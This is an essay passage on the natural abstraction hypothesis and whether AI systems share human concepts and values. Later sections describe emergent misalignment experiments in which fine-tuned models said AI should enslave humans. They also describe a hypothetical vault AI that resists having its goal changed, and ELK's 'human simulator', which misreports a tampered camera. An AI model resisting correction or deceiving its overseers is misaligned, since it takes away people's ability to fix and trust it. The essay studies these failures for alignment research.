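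By this test, a pattern is in the data whether or not anyone notices it, but which patterns a mind notices depends on the mind. Dennett points out that if the same 900 bits were written out as a string of letters and digits, people would hardly be able to tell the bars from random noise. Creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that we miss. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) builds on his account and argues that the everyday picture of the world represents a structure in people's sensory data. That leaves open how much minds with different sensory data would agree.

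### Four things that minds might have to share

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are alike. He asks when a difference between two minds' concepts would count as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he thinks its defenders could explain away nearly any such difference.

If two systems watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, only the first learns the concept "blue". A defender of natural abstractions would attribute the difference to the cameras. The defender would also say that someone on an isolated island has no concept of a laptop because they have never come across one. Physical limits can also explain why a concept is missing. A tarantula would have no useful concept of Bulgaria even if it were exposed to lectures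 on Bulgarian history.

Harwood thinks goals matter as well. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find flowers, and mice presumably recognise the vibrations of an approaching cat. People can learn what the dance means, but it took years of study by researchers who wanted to understand bees. He objects to calling this natural convergence, because one side had to set out to learn the other's concepts.

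A defender who uses all four explanations can claim only that minds converge if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. Harwood considers this dangerously close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, that minds converge if they are exactly the same. For any abstraction someone names, he offers to change one of the four conditions and describe a mind that lacks it.

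He could probably meet that challenge every time without refuting the hypothesis. Every English word is unknown to some speaker, but nearly all speakers know "water". Similarly, every concept could be missing from some mind while a few concepts are present in most of the capable ones. A commenter on the essay suggested the counting numbers, "underwater" and "heavier" as candidates. But "most" is harder to define for minds than for English speakers, because nobody has a list of possible minds or knows how much weight each should get.

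### A game with 36 pixels

Harwood isolates the effect of goals with a simple game. The board is a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, each randomly black or white. The player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the pixel under it. System A gets a point for each pixel that ends up black in the top half or white in the bottom half. System B gets a point for each pixel that ends up white on the outer rim or black in the 4-by-4 centre. The two systems are otherwise identical, and both have to keep their programs short.

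With unlimited memory, system A could have 72 rules, two for each pixel: one for when it is black and one for when it is white. If it has the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", it needs only four. System B can make the same reduction with the concepts "rim" and "centre". Harwood hasn't trained the two systems, but he expects each to develop the concepts that suit its own goal and not the other's.

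The number of pixels in each area shows how little these concepts have to do with one another.

| | Rim | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 10 | 8 |
| Bottom half | 10 | 8 |

The top half of the board contains half of the rim and half of the centre, so knowing that a pixel is in the top half provides no information about whether it is on the rim. If system A finishes with a perfect score of 36, the same board scores 8 + 10 = 18 points under system B's rules, which is the average for a random board.

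This is a good counterexample to the claim that efficient minds in the same environment must share concepts regardless of their goals. It is less relevant to the real world, because the board has no structure for a concept to capture. The pixels start out random, so one pixel's colour doesn't help to predict another's, and the only natural latent connecting them is a trivial constant. Any of the board's 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible arrangements could be somebody's goal. In a forest, by contrast, an observer can infer a good deal about one half of a tree from the other half, regardless of the observer's goals.

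A commenter on the essay suggested letting both systems play on the same board. System A would then have to predict system B's moves, so it would need "rim" and "centre" too. These groupings would also start to appear on the board itself. Once several pixels in the centre had turned black, an observer could guess that the rest would too. The goals of one mind can therefore create patterns that other minds have reason to learn.

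### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth replied beneath the essay that only one of the four conditions is strictly necessary, which is that the systems interact with mostly the same environment. Their senses can differ, but the more they differ, the more capable the systems have to be before their concepts converge. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but these became useful concepts as people's abilities grew.

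He also thinks that the systems' goals and constraints can differ, and he describes a failure to converge when they do as one of the most standard ways to falsify the hypothesis. However, the goals and constraints have to encourage fairly general abilities, and the systems have to acquire those abilities.

This condition follows from Wentworth's claim that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. A fully general system must be able to use nearly all of them, including some it learns along the way. A narrower or weaker system uses only some, and two weak systems are more likely to use the same ones if their senses and goals are similar. Wentworth still expects them to choose from the same discrete set rather than from a continuous range.

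Harwood asked Wentworth whether modeling the world with unnatural abstractions is impossible or just not useful. Wentworth answered that it is possible but takes exponentially more computing power, as in simulating everything at the quantum level, or exponentially more data. A system can also use concepts that don't match the world, but then its predictions will be wrong. He believes that any reasoning that is both efficient and correct relies on natural abstractions, though a given system may use only some of them.

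Another commenter cited deafblind people as evidence that minds with different senses can still share concepts. Helen Keller learned to speak without hearing, and deafblind people using the Tadoma method follow speech by touching the speaker's face. But Keller had a human brain and people to teach her. Her case shows that someone can learn concepts with few of the usual senses, but not that a mind with few senses would form the same concepts by itself.

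### Can the reply be tested?

The condition about general ability could protect the hypothesis from almost any evidence. If a system has no concept of a tree, a defender can say it isn't general enough yet. And if being general means being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions, the defender is right by definition. Harwood made a similar complaint in the discussion. When he pointed out that many systems don't seem to converge, people agreed and moved on to another part of the hypothesis without treating the lack of convergence as evidence against it.

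To avoid this, researchers could measure ability separately, for example by counting the unrelated tasks a system performs well, and decide in advance what score counts as general. They could then train systems with very different goals in one rich simulated world and check whether their concepts become more alike as their scores rise. The comparisons of existing networks don't test this well, since most of those networks learned from similar human data for similar purposes.

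Researchers could test the prediction about discreteness on weaker systems. They could train many small systems with slightly different goals and see whether the systems' concepts fall into separate groups or spread out evenly. They would have to look for real gaps between the groups, not just run a clustering program. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, although it may be the fairest test of Wentworth's claims about weak systems.

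Even if he is right about discreteness, his reply offers little reassurance about systems of middling ability. The hypothesis doesn't determine which natural abstractions such a system will use, so the one its designers need could be missing. The system could also be wrong, as VGG-16 seems to have been when its "animal" dimension included cages and mesh. And once a network has found one good solution to a problem, training does little to push it towards another, so its concepts may depend on which solution it found first. Engineers would most like to give goals to systems of middling ability, because these are still weak enough to correct.

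### Goals that arrive late

In a published conversation earlier in 2024, another researcher had suggested to Wentworth that pressure is useful only to someone who cares about gases in bulk, and not to someone who cares about the exact position of one molecule. Wentworth answered that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the best available summary, because collisions soon make more detailed measurements useless. The researcher objected that knowing the pressure of a gas doesn't help locate one molecule, just as knowing that a pixel is in the top half doesn't help determine whether it is on the rim.

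Wentworth replied that observers' senses determine which states of the world they can tell apart, so their only choice is how much of that information to discard. The researcher concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that natural abstractions must depend on the observer, since an observer with different senses would start from different information.

This is an important concession, but he doesn't think it undermines his plan to find concepts inside an AI. In his example, the players of a game don't find out how to win until quite late. Until then, they do best to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. A mind shaped by goals of this kind would learn many widely useful concepts and could pick up others quickly. In the game of 36 pixels, a player who didn't yet know the target would have to track every pixel separately, and could then form the concept "top half" or "rim" as soon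 as they heard the rules.

Wentworth claims that people have this ability too. He expects that even if an AI developed a goal about some obscure arrangement of molecules, he could understand the concept once he paid attention to it. Grandmasters have learned new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which somewhat supports his claim, but only for concepts that researchers had selected as easy to teach.

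Instruments can also reduce the influence of the senses an observer starts with. People who build thermal cameras can track heat almost as if they could see it. Two minds that keep extending their senses might end up with much the same information, even if they started with very different information. The researcher found this reasonable but wanted a quantitative argument, because a mind's starting point could still influence which instruments it builds.

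The researcher also considered redefining a natural abstraction as a summary that works well for most observers. This definition wouldn't depend on any single observer, but it would depend on how much weight each kind of observer gets. If every target in the pixel game is equally likely, "top half" is no more useful on average than any of the other roughly nine billion sets of 18 pixels. Some groupings can be better than others only if the world has more structure than the board or some goals are more common than others.

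Harwood describes a suggestion that would make the claim easier to measure. Perhaps a small change to a system's goal changes its concepts only a little, and a large change in its concepts requires an exponentially different goal. A few bizarre minds would then not refute the hypothesis. He found the idea promising but knew of no work on it. It would first require a way to measure the difference between two goals and between two sets of concepts.

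### Too many natural abstractions

Charlie Steiner, in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* (2022), worries that there may be too many natural concepts. People have many ways of talking about one another, each with its own concepts, and several of these concepts can have the same name. He thinks that if one of them is natural, nearly all of them probably are, and they may even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then specify most of a goal, but designers would have to choose examples carefully to specify the rest.

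Steiner's example is "human values", but the same thing can happen with "diamond". The word might mean any crystal of the right kind, a stone good enough for jewellery, or the particular stone that the company owns. An AI system could have all three concepts, and all three could be natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* points out that samples of a natural kind can be man-made, like synthetic vitamin C. By that standard, a laboratory-grown diamond is as much a diamond as a mined one, but the company would not want its own stone replaced with one.

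The right concept is harder to specify when the candidates differ less. If two concepts disagree about 1% of cases, the chance that *n* random examples all fail to distinguish them is 0.99ⁿ, so it takes about 300 examples to have a 95% chance of including one that does. If they disagree about 0.1% of cases, it takes about 3,000. In a continuous range, candidates can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no number of examples would be enough.

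In *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* (2022), DragonGod replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more of the methods that can learn efficiently about the world favour it, and if it is easier to locate in an efficient world model. On this view, AI systems will mostly use the most natural version of a concept. DragonGod guesses that for values this is a minimal version, which a commenter interprets as what the different versions have in common.

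Another commenter objected that this amounts to admitting the problem, because the AI would not learn the concept people wanted it to have. When someone asked what use the minimal version would be, the answer was that it would be a safe target to optimise for, with no supporting argument. The diamond example suggests this is doubtful, because all three versions of the concept share the requirement that the thing is a diamond crystal, and a robber who swapped the company's stone for a cheaper diamond would meet it.

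If naturalness comes in degrees, then discreteness means that there are large gaps, with few concepts almost as good as the best ones. A commenter on Harwood's essay described the strong form of the hypothesis roughly this way. Wentworth preferred to say that efficient and correct reasoning uses natural abstractions, but this doesn't obviously imply any gaps. A concept of "tree" that included the largest shrubs would be about as efficient to use and make only slightly worse predictions.

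Any gaps between categories would have to come from the subject matter. Chemistry has them, since carbon atoms have six protons, nitrogen atoms have seven, and nothing is in between. Biology is less tidy because species change over time, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes makes it difficult to say when a new species has become distinct from its ancestor. So categories are probably discrete in some subjects but not in others. That is fairly good news for a goal about diamonds, but designers couldn't rely on discreteness for every goal.

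### The human scale

In February 2026, another critic argued that current AI systems agree because they learn about the world at the scale on which people live. Even their cameras record only the light that human eyes can see. A model trained only on quantum simulations, or only on the movements of galaxies, might have no concept of a dog. The critic doubts that combining all these data would produce a single set of concepts, because physics uses different theories at different scales and they don't fit together smoothly.

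The critic also argues that even the concepts used to describe a gas depend on choices made by physicists. To calculate a gas's entropy in classical physics, they divide the possible states of its molecules into small cells and count them, and nothing in the theory determines how big the cells should be. But this particular choice matters less than it might seem. If *c* is the size of the cells for each molecule, the entropy of N molecules is

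S = *k* ln Γ − N*k* ln *c*,

where Γ is the total volume of available states and *k* is a constant. Changing *c* shifts S by the same amount at every energy. Temperature depends only on how S changes as energy is added, so it stays the same. An observer who could follow individual molecules might divide up the states in a completely different way, but ordinary observers with different cell sizes will agree about the temperature.

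The argument about scale gives more reason to be cautious about the evidence than to reject the hypothesis. Vaults, robbers and diamonds exist at the human scale, so any system that has to protect a diamond from a robber must predict what happens at that scale, whatever data it learned from. A system that could rearrange individual atoms would have more reason to use other concepts.

The critic is right that the explanation for convergence matters. AI systems should keep human concepts when training methods change if the structure of the world makes those concepts hard to avoid. But if the systems have these concepts because they learn from human data, a developer who switched to simulated data could lose some of them. Measurements of today's systems can't rule this out.

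### What makes something a chair

The concept of a chair seems to depend on humans more than the concepts of a dog or a diamond do, because chairs may have nothing in common except that a person can sit on them. An intelligent whale would have no use for a chair, and the concept would not help an observer explain anything on Earth before people existed.

But a concept can depend on human bodies without depending on whether the observer has one. Suppose alien visitors found a warehouse full of chairs and no people. From the first thousand chairs, they could learn the usual height and width of a seat and make good predictions about the next thousand. They might even work out roughly how long human legs are. They could also check as well as we can whether a stool can support a person of normal size. "Chair" is like "rim" after system B has been playing for a while, because somebody's goals produced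 the pattern but any observer can now find it.

One commenter on Harwood's essay made a similar distinction between distance and the metre. Other cultures have measured in yards, cubits and stadia, so if history ran again, people would probably choose different units. But they would still have the concept of distance and think that trees are taller than grass. The boundary between chairs and stools may be more like the metre, while the difference between things people can and can't sit on is more like distance.

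Unusual chairs are harder for an outsider to classify. A doll's chair is too small for anyone to sit on, and museum visitors aren't allowed to sit on an antique throne. A tree stump can be a good seat, but most people wouldn't call it a chair. To classify these as people do, the aliens would have to know about toys, museums and carpentry. They could learn this by studying people, but they would have little reason to if they had come only for the minerals.

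### Concepts in use and concepts within reach

The aliens could learn the concept of a chair, but they might never use it unless prompted. Harwood's examples are mostly about which concepts a mind would use unprompted, whereas Wentworth's strongest arguments are about which ones a capable mind could learn. They can both be right about the honeybees, because people don't normally think in terms of the dance but can learn what it means.

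Engineers can find the concept "diamond" inside a network and attach a goal to it only if the network already represents diamonds when they look. The ability to learn the concept later isn't enough. The network also has to keep using the concept when it plans, or the goal will have no effect on what it does.

If the AI could learn the concept but hasn't yet, the engineers have to teach it first. The hypothesis would make this easier, because a learner with few candidate concepts needs few examples. But the examples would be signals such as photographs and labels, which may fit "looks like a diamond to the camera" just as well as "diamond", so the original problem would return.

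Wentworth's argument about general ability suggests that the engineers could address this by training the system to predict many different things that depend on the stone itself, such as its weight on a scale, how it conducts heat and whether it scratches glass. Representing the diamond separately from the picture would then help the system make those predictions. It would hardly help a system that only had to forecast the camera feed over several ordinary weeks, because the picture would match the stone throughout.

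## Are human values among the abstractions that machines would share?

Engineers can test a system's concept of a diamond with a scale, a thermometer and a sheet of glass, but they have no such instruments for concepts like fairness and love. Many of the goals people would most like to give an AI system depend on concepts of this second kind. A goal could be about the things people care about, such as other people, trees and pain; about human values as a whole, including how people weigh those things against one another; or about something narrower, such as honesty or willingness to accept correction. A machine might share the concepts needed for one of these goals but not for the others.

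### What people care about and how much

In Wentworth's model of a person, the things someone cares about are among the variables X, and the person's values are the utility function *u*. He thinks the inputs to human values are probably natural abstractions, but he is less sure about the values themselves. People can easily share the inputs and still have different values. For example, a diamond's owner and a burglar have the same concept of the diamond but want it in different places.

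The argument that machines would share the inputs to human values is much the same as the argument for trees. An animal with an injured leg limps, protects the leg and learns to avoid whatever hurt it. A latent variable for pain connects these behaviors, so an observer who had never felt pain would still have a reason to infer it. But that variable might cover only what pain does and not how it feels, and how it feels is a large part of what people object to.

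The function *u* is harder to infer. Suppose a city is choosing between two policies and cares only about freedom and safety. The first policy scores 8 for freedom and 3 for safety, and the second scores 4 and 6. If both count equally, the first policy wins 11 to 10. If safety counts double, the second wins 16 to 14. So a system with perfect concepts of freedom and safety could still make the wrong choice.

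What people value on average seems to meet the redundancy condition. If we divided humanity at random into two large groups, an observer could work out the average from either one. But this average describes what people want now, including prejudices they might be glad to lose. People who hope an AI will act on human values often mean something closer to what people would want if they knew more and had thought it over. Nobody has done all that thinking yet, so an observer can't observe the result directly in anyone's current behaviour, and different people might reach different conclusions.

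One commenter on the natural abstraction hypothesis expects it to hold for most things but not for morality, because he thinks there are infinitely many valid moralities. Another replied that shared concepts might still provide the set of possible norms, even if they don't determine which ones to adopt. That seems right, since a system could understand promises, harm and consent well enough to explain every side of a moral dispute without favoring any side.

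### Concepts that may depend on having a human mind

A commenter on the 2025 edition of *The Plan* accepts that natural abstractions exist but makes an exception for concepts that depend on how a mind is built and how it learns. The commenter's examples are "love", "humour" and probably "consciousness". On this view, an AI that had the same senses as people and lived among them might still not find these concepts natural.

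Humour shows how this could happen. People usually judge whether a new joke is funny by noticing whether it amuses them, not by comparing it with a definition. A machine that lacks this reaction could learn from a million examples of jokes and might predict people's laughter very well. But when someone invents a new kind of joke, people will judge it by their own reactions, while the machine will apply whatever rule fitted the old jokes.

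The commenter worries mainly about how people's values change as they become wiser, and thinks the direction of these changes depends heavily on how human minds work. If so, giving an AI all of today's human concepts wouldn't make its values develop as ours would.

One way around this would be to build an AI with an architecture similar to the human mind's, an approach the commenter associates with the researcher Steven Byrnes. Another would be to give the AI an indirect goal, such as coherent extrapolated volition, which means doing what people would want if they knew more and had reflected carefully. The commenter doubts that an AI would form such a complicated concept unless someone taught it, and can't see how anyone would direct the AI's planning at the concept even then.

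A second commenter doubts that there is a compact set of values to find. In this view, a person's values consist of drives, habits, principles and ways of reconciling them, spread throughout the mind, and each part has its function only within that particular mind. Wentworth, by contrast, expects human values to have a simple embedding. Neither has much direct evidence, since nobody has located a whole person's values in a brain or a network.

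### Is a model of the concept enough?

The best reply to the objection about architecture is that a system has to model these concepts to predict people, however it is built. A system with no variable for love will have trouble predicting whether a widow will sell the family home. Language models constantly have to make predictions like this, because people wrote most of the text they learn from. If so, any observer could learn about love, just as any observer could learn about the chairs in the aliens' warehouse.

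This is a good reply to the claim that a machine would lack the concepts altogether. Whether the machine's version of a concept is good enough depends on what the concept is used for. A colour-blind florist can fill an order for red roses by learning which varieties are red, but has to ask someone if a grower delivers a new variety without a label. A machine that models humour from the outside is in the same position, and for ordinary purposes it can ask too.

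Asking people works less well when the machine has a strong incentive to get a particular answer. Suppose its goal is to amuse people, and it measures success by whether they laugh. Laughter is only a signal of amusement, and the machine could produce it with laughing gas. People can see that this isn't what they meant, but the machine would need a model of amusement separate from its model of laughter, and it would have to aim for amusement. Love is even easier to confuse with its signals, because people are sometimes wrong about whether they are in love.

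A system can also model a concept very well without caring about it at all. Con artists, for example, need to understand trust and loneliness very well. Another reply to the objection about architecture is that a system can contain the concepts in human values without its designers being able to point at them. Sharing our architecture makes a system more likely to contain those concepts, but it doesn't make designers more likely to be able to point at them, which a good outcome requires.

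Still, already having the concept is an advantage. Natural selection favoured animals that passed on their genes, but they had no concept of genetic fitness, so fitness couldn't become one of their motives, and they came to want food and sex. A language model that has learned from human writing has some concept of good behaviour before its developers begin rewarding it, so their training could make that concept one of the model's motives.

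### Bad code and bad conduct

The most striking evidence that training can engage a concept of this kind comes from training models to behave badly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) using 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

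After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended dangerous activities to a bored user. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, about 6% of answers were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. In a control experiment, the users in the training data asked for insecure code because they were teaching a class on security. Training on the same flawed code in this context had almost no effect on the model's other behaviour. The harm therefore came from what the code implied about its writer's character, rather than from the code alone.

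Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a tiny model with half a billion parameters.

The same group looked inside the models for a direction that separates bad answers from good ones. In simplified form, they subtracted the model's average internal activity during aligned answers from its average activity during misaligned ones. If *d* is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is the activity at some point in the network, they can remove that direction by replacing *h* with

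*h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*.

When they extracted *d* from one misaligned model and removed it from others trained on different bad data, most of the misaligned behaviour disappeared. Researchers at OpenAI found something similar in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder. The feature most responsible for the misalignment normally responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. They also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse most of the misalignment.

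If a model stored its rules about code, medicine and money separately, changing one of them shouldn't affect the others. The simplest explanation for the results is that the model has a general representation of good and bad conduct, and that shifting it fits the new data more easily than learning an exception for code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) searched for a narrower solution by varying the schedule of one fine-tuning run, and found no strong case of a model that fitted the bad data equally well but behaved better in general. It also compared how fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, and found a moderate to high overlap between the two sets of shifts.

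The directions are weaker as evidence of convergence. The misaligned models in the experiment on removing *d* all started as copies of one network, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and were then trained further in different ways. They probably share a direction for bad conduct because they inherited it from that network. To show that separately trained networks converge, researchers would have to find corresponding directions in networks that started with nothing in common.

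### Where the general representation could come from

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains why bad behaviour spreads with its *persona selection model* (2026). In this account, a language model is something like an author who can write many characters. The model learns to simulate these characters from human text, and later training refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to.

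This explains the results with insecure code if we treat fine-tuning as evidence about which character is speaking. Let M be a generally malicious character and N a character who sabotages code but is otherwise decent. After the model has seen the data D,

P(M | D) / P(N | D) = [P(D | M) / P(D | N)] · [P(M) / P(N)].

Both characters would write the insecure code, so P(D | M) and P(D | N) are about equal and the ratio of the two characters hardly changes. If the human text made M four times as likely as N to begin with, M will still be about four times as likely after thousands of examples. When the user is teaching a class, a helpful teacher also fits the data, and helpful teachers are much more common than either. (The model in the original experiment still answered most questions acceptably, so training doesn't simply swap one character for another.)

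Zhang and colleagues found that the structure was partly there before the model's bad training. They recorded how the model represented each test question before that training, and could use this to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They could also do this with representations from the pre-trained model, which had not yet learned to be an assistant.

All this fits the idea that the model learned a general concept of bad conduct from people, but it can't show that another kind of mind would form one. Villains in fiction tend to be bad in several ways, and people describe very different acts with the same words, such as "cruel" and "selfish". A model that predicts human text would learn to connect these acts even if only human culture linked them. The models in these experiments had also been trained as assistants, so the direction might partly represent the opposite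 of what developers rewarded, rather than "bad".

A more hopeful interpretation is that the connection also exists in people. Someone who doesn't care about others may well write dangerous code and give dangerous medical advice, so a concept of callousness helps to predict both. If so, an alien studying humans would have a reason to learn the concept, which would make it natural in the same sense as "chair". The alien still wouldn't necessarily have any such concept for its own conduct.

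Removing the influence of human examples is difficult. *Taking the Training Wheels Off*, an essay on aligning language models without personas, considers filtering one virtue out of the training data and checking whether a model could recover it, but the author couldn't think of a virtue distinctive and self-contained enough to filter out. The essay also suggests "pessimal pretraining", which means training a model on as much misaligned text as possible and then seeing how well aligned it can become. Some good characters would remain in the data, so success would not show that a model can learn goodness without examples, but it would show how much the usual methods depend on having many examples.

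### Can a learned character grow up?

Some people think it is good news that these concepts come from humans, whether or not other minds would share them. The newsletter issue *Monday AI Radar 22* summarises the argument that pre-training gives a model a "normative prior", a tendency to act on human values as well as an understanding of them. On this view, later training only has to steer the model among values it is already inclined towards, so developers should expect partial alignment by default. The argument requires that the AI learns from people and that what it learned survives, but it doesn't require natural abstractions in Wentworth's sense.

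In March 2026, J Bostock argued in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* that safety based on personas, the characters that models play, won't survive the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostock accepts for the sake of argument that Anthropic's account of personas is roughly correct, and that current models have a decent representation of their characters' values. Suppose a robot running Claude is making coffee and a baby is in the way. A friendly character won't suggest kicking the baby aside. If the suggestion did come up, the character would foresee that the result would be coffee and an injured baby, and would choose something else.

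The trouble starts when the system has to evaluate options that no human has ever understood. The training text contains no real examples of a kind superintelligence, so the model has to extrapolate. People extrapolate too, but Bostock thinks they do it by holding a model of how the world is and a model of how they would like it to be, and adjusting the two to fit each other as they learn. A language model would instead become superintelligent mainly through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. Nothing in that process updates the character's values the way the same discoveries would update a person's, so its values would end up different.

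Bostock doesn't expect natural abstractions to prevent this, since a superintelligence would predict better than people do and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem wouldn't apply. Bostock also doubts that the good has a simple natural abstraction. To Bostock, people who believe they have found one usually seem to have left out much of what others value. If human values are very complicated, a learner that prefers simple explanations will tend to settle on something else.

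One commenter replies that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no kind, superintelligent examples to copy either. They would also have to use some particular method. Selecting embryos seems fairly safe but can only raise intelligence by a limited amount, while altering adult brains could distort people's values much as reinforcement learning might distort Claude's. The commenter argues that it is unfair to compare personas with an unspecified ideal of human growth, but doesn't claim that personas are safe. This weakens Bostock's comparison but not the argument that values can change during the process.

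Another commenter defends personas more directly, arguing that a model that becomes superintelligent won't suddenly switch to predicting what a superintelligence would do. Developers alternate between training its abilities and training its character, so the motives they have encouraged should mostly persist. For this commenter, the real danger is a character that only appeared good, such as one that resents its work but hides this until it has enough power. Other defenders point out that a character can have knowledge that no human has and still be recognisably the same character. Some would avoid the question by aligning only systems of about human ability and using them for safety research.

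These replies are more convincing for gradual changes near the human level than for the distant cases that concern Bostock. Researchers can measure, at least up to a point, how far a character persists under much heavier training. Anthropic isn't sure that its account will continue to hold, because longer and more intensive later training might make AI systems less like characters, and this training had already grown substantially during 2025.

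There is some evidence that developers can train quite detailed values into current models. In *How well do models follow their constitutions?*, a study posted on LessWrong in March 2026, aryaj, Rajamanoharan and Nanda divided Anthropic's published description of Claude's intended character into 205 testable statements. An automated auditor then held long conversations with seven models and tried to get them to violate the statements. The violation rate was about 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had not trained on the document, and 2.9% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained on it. Better general training may explain part of the improvement, because Sonnet 4.5 also improved on Sonnet 4 without special training on the document.

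The researchers also tested models against the rules of a competing company, with these results:

| Model | Violations of Anthropic's document | Violations of OpenAI's document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 2.5% |

Each model did better on the document written by its own developer. Many of the rules concern a company's policies rather than morality, and the tests for the two documents were different, so the scores don't directly measure moral disagreement. But if learning from human text led every capable model to a single detailed set of values, the choice of developer would probably matter less than it did here.

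### Honesty and accepting correction

A narrower goal could avoid some of these difficulties. Engineers wouldn't need a complete account of human values if the system told them the truth and let them fix its mistakes. Wentworth, for example, expects "user intention" to be easier to specify than "human values".

Honesty looks like a good candidate because its core is simple. An honest system says only what it believes, and any mind that exchanges information with others has a use for distinguishing what a speaker says from what the speaker believes. The edge cases are harder, because a system could mislead the engineers using only true statements. For instance, it could report that the camera shows a diamond when it knows the camera is looking at a photograph. To avoid this, it needs a model of what the engineers will infer and which of their mistaken inferences matter to them. Even simple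 honesty is not yet reliable in practice, since all the Claude models in the study of constitutions tended to make up claims.

Corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, has a different problem. *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (2026) explains that researchers believed it was desirable, because designers may not get a system's preferences right the first time, but unnatural, because an agent that wants something usually has a reason to keep wanting it.

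Suppose a system's only goal is to keep the diamond in the vault. The owners decide to sell the diamond and want to give the system a new goal. The system estimates a 90% chance that the diamond will stay if it resists the change, and no chance if it accepts. Resisting is therefore worth 0.9 under its current goal and accepting is worth 0, so it resists, even if it knows that the owners consider that goal a mistake.

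"Unnatural" here describes corrigible behaviour, not the concept of corrigibility. People often write about obedience, deference and changing one's mind, so a language model can easily learn what accepting correction means. The system in the vault also needs a concept of correction to resist it effectively. The natural abstraction hypothesis could therefore be right about the concept of corrigibility without making a corrigible system any easier to build. The designers would still need to make deference part of the system's goals.

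The concept also becomes less clear when the system can influence the people who correct it. If it tells the owners that diamond prices are likely to rise next year, they may decide not to sell. The system might say the same thing whether it was giving useful advice or trying to avoid being changed. Telling these apart depends on why the system spoke and whether the owners would approve of being influenced this way, which brings back some of the questions about human values that the narrower goal was supposed to avoid.

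## Can a goal be attached to a concept found inside a network?

Even if the system guarding the vault has exactly the engineers' concept of a diamond, the engineers still have to make that concept its goal. They could train the system on labels and hope that its goal attaches to the right concept, as in Wentworth's alignment by default, or they could find the concept inside the network and attach the goal to it themselves.

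### What twenty wrong labels cost

The engineers collect 1,000 recordings from the vault and use the camera images to label each one by whether the diamond was there. Somebody had fooled the camera in 20 of the recordings, so those labels are wrong. The system has a variable for "the diamond is in the room" and another for "the camera shows a diamond", and training has to link the labels to one of them.

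The camera variable predicts all 1,000 labels. The diamond variable predicts 980, so a description of the labels that uses it also needs a list of the exceptions. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 recordings out of 1,000, and picking out the right one takes

log₂ (1000 choose 20) ≈ 138 bits.

A learner that favours short descriptions will therefore choose the camera, unless the camera variable takes at least 138 bits more to specify than the diamond variable. It probably doesn't, because naming any one variable in a world model with a million variables takes only about 20 bits, and the system has to compute the camera image anyway to predict it.

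The concept "what the labeller believes" fits the labels as well as the concept "diamond" does. A system that predicts people needs a variable for their beliefs, and an observer can work out what someone believes from many separate things they say and do. The belief may therefore be as natural an abstraction as the diamond. If so, both are candidates, and naturalness gives no reason to prefer either.

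As in Wentworth's argument about raters, adding more labels of the same quality puts the diamond description further behind. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, listing the exceptions takes about 1,409 bits. Better labels help, since listing 2 errors in 1,000 takes only 19 bits, but even with no errors the two descriptions tie. To favour the diamond, the engineers need cases where the camera is wrong and the label is right. If they opened the vault after each of the 20 break-ins and corrected the labels, the camera description would need the 138 bits for exceptions instead. "What the labeller believes" would still fit every label, though, because the engineers believe what they saw in the vault.

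Only predictable mistakes by the engineers count against the diamond variable. If they had pressed the wrong key 20 times at random, neither variable would predict the errors, and both descriptions would have to list them. Neural networks also don't literally search for the shortest description, so the calculation indicates the direction of training's bias more reliably than its size.

### The human simulator

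ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the fullest account of this problem. In its example, engineers add a second output, called the reporter, to the trained predictor. The reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The engineers train it on situations that people can fully understand, for example with a weak AI operating the vault, and hope that it will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

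ARC describes two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag. The human simulator uses only the video and the system's actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that. If people make even one mistake in the training data, the simulator fits better, because it copies the mistake. Later, when a robber undetectably tampers with the camera, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

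ARC searched for a better method by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a case where it fails. One proposal was to penalise complexity, because the simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a definition for each human concept. The breaker answered that the size of the human model is fixed, but the translator's definitions get longer as the predictor's variables get further from human ones. A definition of a diamond in terms of atoms is long, and one in terms of physical fields is longer.

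The natural abstraction hypothesis would help the builder. If the predictor already has a variable for the diamond, the translation is short no matter how much else the predictor models. But a predictor that deals with people may also already have a model of what they believe, and then the simulator is short too.

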